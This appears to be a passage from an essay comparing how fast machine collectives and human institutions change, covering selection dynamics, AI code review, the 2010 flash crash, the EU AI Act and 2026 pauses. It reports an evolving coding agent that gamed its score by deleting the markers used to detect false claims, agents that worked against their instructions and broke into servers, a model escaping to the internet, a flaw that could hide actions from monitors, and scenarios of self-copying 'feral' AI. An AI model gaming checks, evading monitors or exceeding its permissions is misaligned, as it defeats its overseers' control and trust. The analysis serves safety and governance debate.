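Perreault warned that his results might not apply to norms, institutions or political structures, which can't be measured with callipers as a pot can. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, compared how features of social organisation changed in sub-Saharan Africa with how they changed in island southeast Asia and the Pacific. Features that changed relatively quickly in one region tended to change relatively quickly in the other, which suggests that some parts of a society are generally harder to change. But we can't tell from relative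 rates how many years a change takes.

We can roughly compare the speed of institutional and genetic change by counting how long something new takes to go from rare to normal. American states have clear records because each passes its own laws. Massachusetts made school attendance compulsory in 1852, and Mississippi became the last of the 48 states to do so in 1918. Wisconsin passed the first lasting law on compensation for injured workers in 1911, and Mississippi was again the last, in 1948. Practices that need no vote can spread faster. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied 259 farmers in two Iowa communities and found that all but two had switched to hybrid maize between 1928 and 1941.

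| Change | Years | Human generations |
|---|---|---|
| Adult milk digestion in central Europe | about 4,000 | about 160 |
| Compulsory schooling in 48 American states | 66 | 2.6 |
| Compensation for injured workers in the same states | 37 | 1.5 |
| Hybrid maize in two Iowa communities | 13 | 0.5 |

These examples make institutions look somewhat faster than they are. They include only changes that eventually reached almost everyone, and many good rules never do. The count also starts with the first adopter, which leaves out the years of argument before that, and a law on school attendance doesn't put every child in a classroom. But even if each institutional change had taken ten times as long, it would still have been faster than the genetic one.

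Human institutions already change faster than human genes, so outpacing biological evolution is a low standard for machines. A collective of AI agents that took 50 years to change one of its rules would easily meet it, but would still be slower than American legislatures were to change the law on injured workers. Only microbes evolve fast enough to be a demanding comparison. At one hospital, the share of staphylococcal infections resistant to penicillin rose from a minority to a majority in two years, less time than Iowa farmers took to change their seed.

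The agents' mailboxes spread faster than any of these, but Gingerich's finding applies to them too. Four days is a very short interval, and short intervals produce the highest measured rates. The agents might have kept using mailboxes for years, or replaced them a week later and then gone back. A fair comparison with institutions would follow a machine collective's working methods for decades, but no collective of language-model agents has existed that long.

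## Would selection change machine collectives faster than human institutions?

The July agents' mailboxes spread because one agent after another saw the idea and copied it. Selection can also change a population, without any member learning anything, when some members leave more copies of themselves than others. Several writers expect selection to change AI far faster than it ever changed living things. Whether it would also change machine collectives faster than human institutions change depends on how quickly the collectives can produce new versions of themselves and identify the better ones.

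### What selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA. Members of a population must differ, their successors must resemble them, and some variants must spread more than others. Suppose a company gives its invoice-checking agents slightly different checklists and each month reuses the checklists of the agents that made the fewest mistakes. The checklists are then under selection, even though every agent has the same weights.

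Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI will easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. There will be many AI systems, adapted to different users. Developers base new systems on old ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier data and designs. Customers will adopt some systems more than others.

Meeting the conditions for selection guarantees some change, but perhaps very little. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of stars. An astronomer is more likely to see a long-lived star than one that soon explodes, but the long-lived star doesn't pass its long life on to other stars. Selection can build up complex features only if copying is accurate over many generations and new members keep replacing a large part of the population.

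### Why good companies don't multiply

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern asks why the descendants of one superb firm from fifty years ago don't now run every industry, as they might if companies evolved like bacteria. Companies vary a great deal, and bankruptcy removes some of the worst, but a company can't replicate itself. Because a company consists of people, a new division or spin-off may have nothing of what made the parent successful.

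Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about inheritance. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can build up over only about four generations before they are lost. DNA is copied with roughly one error per hundred million letters, so it can preserve a useful change for millions of generations. Yudkowsky therefore attributes the complex features of companies mainly to human design and thinks bankruptcy adds a little information about which designs work.

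Companies can also copy one another's ideas without reproducing, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes. Another commenter replies that few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control, although its advocates had promoted it since the 1930s. Companies do imitate each other, but the imitator has to work out from outside what makes a rival good and then persuade its own staff to change.

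*What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that automated firms will evolve because their staff would consist of weights, instructions and files, which anyone with access could copy. This reasoning is sound for the staff, but a copied firm would still need its own customers, licences and premises, and a second copy in the same town would compete with the first. Its owners would also need time to find out whether it was any good, since measuring its annual profit would take a year.

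### How long a takeover takes

The speed of selection depends on how much better a variant does in each generation and how long a generation lasts. Suppose 1% of a population has a variant that spreads 10% faster per generation than the alternative. The time until 99% have it is as follows.

1. At first there is one carrier for every 99 others, a ratio of 1/99.
2. At the end there are 99 carriers for every other member, a ratio of 99.
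3. The ratio therefore has to grow 99 × 99, or 9,801, times.
4. If it grows continuously at 10% per generation, it grows by a factor of e^(0.1t) in t generations.
5. This gives t = (2 ln 99)/0.1, or about 92 generations.

| Length of a generation | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 23,000 years | 2,300 years |
| 6 months | 460 years | 46 years |
| 1 week | 18 years | 1.8 years |
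| 1 hour | 38 days | 4 days |

Yudkowsky says that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread. That figure follows if the gene starts as a single copy in a population of 100,000.

Most useful mutations never take over a population. One with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of doing so. Otherwise, it usually disappears while it still has few carriers, because of genetic drift, which is chance change in how common a gene variant is. Something similar happened to the first mailbox in July.

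### What counts as a generation

Hendrycks writes that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Eighty years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, so billions of generations would require a new one every second or two. A computer can copy a small file that quickly, but selection also requires determining which variants did better in each generation.

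The company with the checklists might need a minute to write a new one, an hour to try it on old invoices with known errors, and a year to learn whether the tax office accepts the results. A checklist with a 10% advantage could take over in four days if the company judged it by the old invoices, but the takeover would take 92 years if the company waited for the tax office each time. The faster test is useful only if success on old invoices predicts success with the tax office.

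Gwern describes systems in which a fast inner process of learning runs inside a slow outer one. The inner process learns a lot from each example but may be pursuing the wrong goal. The outer process, such as bankruptcy or death, is wasteful but measures what ultimately matters. A company that learned only from going bankrupt would get a single yes or no about millions of decisions and could not tell which of them ruined it. An automated firm would probably do most of its adapting through fast internal tests. Copying its staff would not shorten the time it takes to find out whether the firm can survive in the market.

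A collective with an operator can change much faster by decision than by selection. When a company decides that a new model is better, it switches every copy to it, perhaps in a day. Selection would be slower because new weights take longer to produce than new checklists. The takeover formula describes a population with nobody in charge. Under that formula, if a developer released a model every six months, a variant with a 10% advantage would take 46 years to spread, which is longer than American states took to adopt compensation for injured workers.

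### Identical copies leave nothing to select

The biologist George Price found an equation that covers any population in which some members leave more copies than others:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

z is a trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A member's relative success, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much success and the trait vary together. In the last term, Δz is any difference in the trait between a member and its copies, and E is the average over all members.

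Suppose half of the company's agents check each invoice once and half check it twice, so the average is 1.5 checks. The company then makes 0.8 new agents for each agent that checks once and 1.2 for each that checks twice. Each new agent inherits its predecessor's habit exactly.

1. Agents that check once are 0.2 below average in success and 0.5 below average in checks. Multiplying the two gives 0.1.
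2. Agents that check twice are 0.2 and 0.5 above average, which also gives 0.1.
3. The covariance is the average of these products, 0.1, so the average rises from 1.5 checks to 1.6.

If every agent already checks twice, none is above or below average, so the covariance is zero. The company can discard nine tenths of its agents every night and the average will stay at two.

The original argument for machine collectives contains a conflict, because the same trait can't be perfectly uniform and stable and also evolve quickly. If all the copies share the same goals, the first term is zero for those goals, and if the goals never drift, the second term is zero too. Selection among the copies then can't change those goals.

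Operators can try to keep the goals fixed and vary the methods, since the equation applies to each trait separately. Selection can improve a checklist without changing its purpose, but it can also change traits that nobody is monitoring. If the company keeps the agents that clear the most invoices per hour, it will tend to keep agents that skip the second check, and carefulness will decline even though no manager asked for that. An operator who wants stable goals has to make sure that no change in them helps an agent succeed, which is difficult without a reliable way to inspect its agents' goals.

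Sharing lessons also reduces the variation that selection acts on. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers constantly borrow from one another, as some bacteria exchange genes with unrelated neighbours. The more that improvements spread between lineages, the less of the change selection explains. If a hospital network sends a corrected dose to every agent overnight, it improves by teaching them, without waiting for the agents with the old dose to fail. Afterwards, all the agents use the same dose, so selection can't act on differences in dose.

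### Variation by design

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, considers AI systems whose components and learning rules could evolve. According to a press release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, such systems could pass on traits acquired during use and make improvements by design instead of waiting for beneficial mutations to arise by chance.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, already combines design with selection.

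1. A person supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it.
2. A language model reads earlier versions of the program and proposes changes.
3. The test scores each new version.
4. A database keeps good and varied versions for the model to build on in the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Given more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. A computer can score the answers to all these problems. A ministry trying to improve its schools has no equivalent test, and relying on a badly chosen one could quickly make the schools worse.

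The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on a set of real software bugs and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark. The underlying model's weights stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. The archive mattered because agents with mediocre scores sometimes had excellent descendants. When Zhang and colleagues built only on the latest version, the agents improved much less.

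One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Each of its 80 rounds took about four hours on average, much longer than copying the code takes. Still, few organisations could revise their working methods 80 times in two weeks and measure the result each time.

The score was also a weakness. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

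Later systems tried to reduce the waste. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) found a record-breaking arrangement of circles in a square after about 150 trial programs, where earlier systems had needed thousands. The Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) chose which agents to modify based on how well their descendants did, because an agent's own score had proved a poor guide to the quality of its descendants.

### Selection within collectives and between them

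Selection can act on agents inside a collective and on whole collectives at the same time, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose two firms each start with 100 agents, and Firm A has more helpers, which are agents that stop work to warn colleagues about problems. The other agents get more of their own work done, so in either firm they leave 10% more copies than the helpers do. But warnings benefit the whole firm, so Firm A grows faster. A helper leaves 1.5 copies a month in Firm A and one in Firm B.

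| | Helpers at the start | Helpers after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 153 (78%) |
| Firm B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 108 (19%) |
| Both firms | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 261 (54%) |

The share of helpers falls within each firm but rises overall, because Firm A grows much faster. The overall rise may not last, because helpers will be a minority in Firm A after 15 months if the agents that don't help keep their 10% advantage.

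A firm could make all its agents from one template each month, so that no agent gains by neglecting the others. Bodies use much the same method. Gwern notes that a person's trillions of cells cooperate so well that only a handful begin to turn into cancers over a long life. This uniformity stops selection inside a collective, which makes selection between collectives more effective.

Selection among whole collectives also has far fewer variants to act on. Ten firms that each run a thousand identical agents provide only ten variants, and a firm's success takes longer to judge than an agent's. Evolution at this level could be quite slow unless somebody started a great many collectives.

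This difficulty is worse for human groups. Gwern argues that selection between whole cultures is very weak, because large cultures rarely die out, last for centuries or millennia, and change their customs too quickly for selection to keep up. If so, the fairly rapid change Perreault measured in human technologies must have come mostly from learning and imitation within societies. Selection between groups is probably not the main way institutions improve, though machine collectives would have the advantage if it were.

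Selection also depends on relative success. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction but doesn't become more common, because it helps members without the gene just as much. In July, an agent that posted a discovery to the message board helped all the others equally, so selection among individual agents wouldn't have favoured posting. The agents posted anyway, probably in part because their training had reinforced it.

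### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks worries more about what AI would become than about how fast it would evolve. He expects selection to produce selfish systems, meaning systems that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company may tell its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will sometimes win business that the others can't. Systems that are hard to switch off, or that only appear useful, will also tend to stay in use.

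He doesn't expect cooperation to protect people. Animals often help relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to humans. Competition between groups can make members kind to one another and vicious to outsiders, as it does in chimpanzee troops. People would benefit only while they had something to offer the group.

Hendrycks supports the claim that competition erodes safety by comparing Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with later systems. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, whereas its successors learned for themselves in ways their makers only partly understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance, but not that the newer systems were more selfish.

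Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. They object that those conditions also cover dog breeding, which has often produced the opposite of selfishness. Dogs that bite people leave few puppies because their owners won't breed from them. AI is still domesticated in this sense, since people decide which systems to develop, copy and discard. The traits that selection favours depend on who does the selecting, so Hendrycks can't infer selfishness from the three conditions alone.

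Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish airlines whose planes crash. The two admit that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors, and that its makers understand it less well. They compare modern developers to breeders before genetics, who could produce better potatoes without knowing why their methods worked but sometimes got poisonous ones. They also stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people can deliberately breed dogs to fight.

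The July incident suggests that developers can also select for dangerous traits by accident. OpenAI's agents were domesticated, since the company controlled which models it trained and released. Yet its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing, which nobody there wanted. Charles Darwin called a related process unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention it, but they rely mainly on developers weeding out bad traits, which works only for traits the developers notice.

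### When nobody controls the copying

Domestication ends if AI systems copy themselves without human control. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry even says that selection gives a better reason to expect selfish machines than the more common argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve if one survives and gains power.

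Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think current methods are moving towards the second. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that even the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder's system, because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce.

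Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about models whose weights anyone can download. They argue that these models have no central breeder, since thousands of users copy and modify them for different purposes. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers also bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dominant type. This answer is persuasive as long as people do the selecting, but it wouldn't apply if a single modified system began to copy itself.

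Another objection is that breeders select cows for their milk and dogs for their coats, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which is what lets people control animals. Boudry points out that chess computers far surpassed human champions without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose moves, so agents that break into other companies' servers are a much better test, and they have already proved difficult to control.

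If AI systems began to reproduce on their own, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove. Boudry accepts this point from Müller and colleagues, who compare it to antibiotic resistance. He thinks AI systems will probably escape control in this way eventually, through an accident or malice, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. However, he and Friederich write that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, so decades of containing them are limited evidence about programs that could evolve.

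The takeover formula would also apply most directly in this case. Nobody would be choosing between versions, so a generation could be as short as the time an agent needs to find another computer and copy itself there. Versions would be selected by whether they survived, which would be clear almost at once. Selection could then work faster than any legislature, but the collective would get better at spreading, which might have nothing to do with the work its makers wanted done.

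### Changing what succeeds

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers whether a society could steer such a process. Like Shulman, Bostrom imagines copied human minds that multiply until their incomes fall to subsistence. Minds that gave up leisure, or outsourced most of their thinking to specialised modules, would outcompete those that kept their hobbies and friendships. The losers might die out or survive with a shrinking share of the world's resources. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and argues only that nobody should assume evolution will keep producing things people value.

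One response would be to stop harmful variants from appearing. But as with Forethought's permanent institutions, error correction wouldn't prevent changes that come from learning. Preventing those changes might require banning experiments altogether. Bostrom prefers to change which variants succeed, for example by taxing ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidising the others.

A single country that did this would become less productive than its rivals. Selection would return, this time between countries, and those with the subsidies would lose ground or abandon them. Bostrom adds that they might abandon the subsidies in advance if they foresaw this. This is a problem for Boudry and Friederich, who expect intelligent planning to leave less and less room for blind selection, because every country could plan intelligently and still end up with a result that none of them wanted.

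Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. Because it would have no outside competitors, it could protect less efficient ways of life indefinitely. He also warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

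## Where do human institutions set the pace, and what follows where they do not?

A collective of agents that improved its methods every few hours would still have to wait for people. Suppose a company's agents design a better water pump in an afternoon. An engineer must approve the drawings, investors must fund the tooling, a foundry must cast the parts, a regulator must certify the pump, and water companies must decide to buy it. If these steps take two years, agents that worked a thousand times faster would put the pump on sale only an afternoon sooner.

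Some of these limits are firmer than others. Molten iron takes time to cool regardless of company policy, but a manager can drop the requirement for an engineer to approve drawings at any time. A human step that slows machines today may disappear because machines become able to do it, or just because people stop requiring it.

### What happened to code review

Software is the best place to look for this, because developers took up AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily. Daily use doesn't mean AI does most of their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests across 224 organisations by the end of the period it covered. The true share is probably higher, since some AI use leaves no trace.

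He and colleagues studied a company that went much further. It sells customer-support software and doesn't limit its developers' use of AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. Before the target was set, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By the end of the study, that had risen to 44.3, 2.09 times as many.

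To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and rose further with more use. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 in total, which is lower than the raw figure because it excludes anything that affected the whole company. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

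Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Human attention therefore stayed about the same, and most of the extra code did not receive it. When people did review AI-written code, it took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other code of similar size.

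Less review did no obvious harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI, so other firms should expect smaller gains.

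Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular code repositories, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72% of the recorded review comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments autonomously. Interviews in the same study suggest that developers are turning to AI review because the volume of code is growing. AI review reduces their workload, but it is a weaker check if the reviewing model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

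### From lines of code to users

Merged code has to go through further stages before it becomes a product that somebody uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of AI's effect remains after each stage. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts code, and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

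| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. An elasticity of 0.25 is close to zero, which would mean that neither can replace the other.

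A simplified version of their model shows what the number implies. Let A be the amount of code, H the human effort spent turning it into a product, and Y the finished output. If both inputs matter equally, then:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Suppose A and H both start at 1, so Y is also 1, and human effort never changes.

1. If agents double the amount of code, Y rises to (1/16 + 1/2)^(−1/3), or 1.21.
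2. If they produce ten times as much code, Y rises to 1.26.
3. If they produce an unlimited amount, the first term disappears and Y is 2^(1/3), which is still 1.26.

The equal weights are invented, but any elasticity below 1 produces such a ceiling, much as Amdahl's law does. The ceiling rises if AI takes over some of the human work, as automated reviewers did at He and colleagues' company.

Customers also limit the pace. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch hasn't risen in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study leaves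 out software that companies build for their own use, where AI might be helping more.

### Money, chips and signatures

Agents cost money to run. At He and colleagues' company, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times in that period, so spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold. A company with large profits can afford this, but a school or a town council may not be able to.

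The companies that build the models need a great deal of money. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares that November. Investors therefore have some influence over how quickly new models arrive. Chip production also affects the pace, because a company can buy a larger share of existing chips, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

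Legal authority also limits agents. A thousand agents can draft a planning application in minutes, but only the planning authority can grant permission. A contract that an agent negotiates legally binds the company that runs the agent, so the company has a reason to check what it is agreeing to. These limits apply only to work that needs somebody else's recognition, so they didn't constrain the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers.

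### Five seconds in May 2010

For decades, machines have traded in financial markets faster than anyone can supervise. The best-known failure is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The account below follows the joint report by the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.
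2. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.
3. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew, and the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds.

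In the last 14 seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts around. During the pause, the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

It's uncertain how much of the recovery the halt caused, because nobody can rerun the day without it. The halt covered only the futures. Shares in individual companies kept falling, and some sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' prices minutes earlier.

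Even so, the exchange could stop trading without anyone having to think faster than the machines, because a rule set in advance required a halt after a sudden fall. Nobody had to understand this particular fall before the rule took effect, and the regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. A company could set similar rules for its agents, such as automatically stopping an evaluation whenever agents that are supposed to be isolated start exchanging messages. Such a rule would have taken the decision away from OpenAI's on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the evaluation in June 2026.

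Rules of this kind need a trigger that a computer can measure and an operator with the power to stop everyone. A price is easy to measure, but a trigger for agents that are slowly misleading their managers would be much harder to write. If it produced many false alarms, people would soon ask to switch it off.

### Seven years for a European law

Institutions are slowest when they have to agree on new rules. The European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices, shows how long this can take.

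| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force, with most high-risk duties due in August 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

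On this timetable, a rule about hiring software will take more than six and a half years to get from proposal to application, and a rule about medical devices more than seven. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Postponing the rules took only about eight months, so the same institutions can evidently move faster when they have a deadline and agree on what to do.

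Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the meeting of AI and politics to hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, which helps widen the gap in speed he describes. The comparison fits legislation, but an institution that already has the authority to act can be much quicker.

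### The pauses of 2026

Several AI developers slowed themselves down in 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the pause to block internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

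Employees of the AI companies had already asked for a more general way to slow down. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, they published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) covered it that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it soon had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but doesn't call for an immediate one. Its reason is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Bostrom expected a single country to face the same problem if it taxed its most efficient minds.

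On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing, which will recover some of the lost time, and that Amodei wants federal law to require independent testing and a speed limit because voluntary measures can't bind every company.

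OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a plan to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Society could relax the limits as safety measures improve. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company also says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

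Like the exchange's five-second halt, Anthropic's 14-day wait applies without anyone having to win an argument for it at the time. But unlike the traders, who couldn't overrule the exchange, Anthropic can drop its wait whenever it likes. The wait would also achieve little if nobody used it to examine the new model.

Critics disagree about how much further a slowdown should go. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to worry less about a slowdown in America alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13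 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. If American companies held back their models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might not close. That argument supports delays of months better than the many years Lifland thinks are needed.

### AI as another kind of institution

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and his co-authors see AI as a *social technology*, a systematic way of organising relations among people, like a market or a bureaucracy. They reject the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that machines and institutions are rivals. A language model connects its users with the huge number of people who wrote the text it learned from, although the users see only the machine.

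The essay draws on Herbert Simon, who studied both AI and public administration. Simon thought people build institutions because their own minds can't handle the complexity of the world. Institutions simplify it. A price, for example, reduces everything about a product to one number. Each simplification leaves something out, and somebody usually gains from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders agreed on a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to raise it to a higher grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed but found the technical system hard to challenge.

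Farrell and his co-authors expect AI to simplify in new ways and to create new winners and losers. They doubt that it will perfect administration by carrying out leaders' orders exactly, because officials do much more than pass orders down. Officials running an employment programme may have to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the people who most need work. These goals have no common unit, so no calculation can find the correct balance. Officials at every level work out compromises, and these small adjustments make up much of an organisation's coordination.

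Patel's automated firm, where copies of the chief executive replace the middle managers, faces a serious objection. The copies might pass on instructions perfectly and still leave nobody to discover that the instructions conflict. An AI manager could make compromises between conflicting instructions, but the firm would have no objective way to score them, so it would be hard to train the manager to make better ones.

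The essay is less convincing when it says that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. Whatever the July agents were, they pursued a shared project for days against their instructions. Calling AI a social technology also doesn't make it harmless, since a market can do things that no trader intended.

### Using AI to decide faster

If AI can become part of an institution, it could also speed the institution up. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) proposes a way to do this for complicated policies such as the move to clean energy. Experts can learn from meetings what people want and who might act, but they need computer models to follow a policy's effects through a whole economy, and those models often use old data. AI could record a meeting, turn its arguments into data for a model, and give participants the results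 while they are still talking. This could help groups see trade-offs earlier and agree faster, though the paper presents that as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It also warns that some AI tools could weaken the relationships people need to solve problems together.

Whether a faster decision is better depends on what the time was used for. When a town council has to replace its bankrupt bus operator, somebody must collect bids, compare prices and summarise 400 letters from residents. AI could do this in minutes, and nothing would be lost. But the council also allows three weeks for objections. In that time, a nurse may learn that the cheapest bid drops the 5:10 bus, find eleven colleagues who depend on it, and come to the meeting. If the council voted within the hour, it would have the same bids and letters, but she would have no time to object.

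Delay also gives people a chance to change their minds and helps the losers accept the result. Twelve nurses who lose the vote after a fair hearing may still think the council treated them properly. An accurate AI summary of their likely objections wouldn't have the same effect, because they would have had no part in the decision. Waiting can also do serious harm, especially if the town has no buses in the meantime. The council could run a temporary service at once and keep the three weeks for the permanent contract, but only if the temporary decision is easy to reverse.

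### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their place in such decisions without any machine taking it by force.

1. Firms, governments and cultural institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles.
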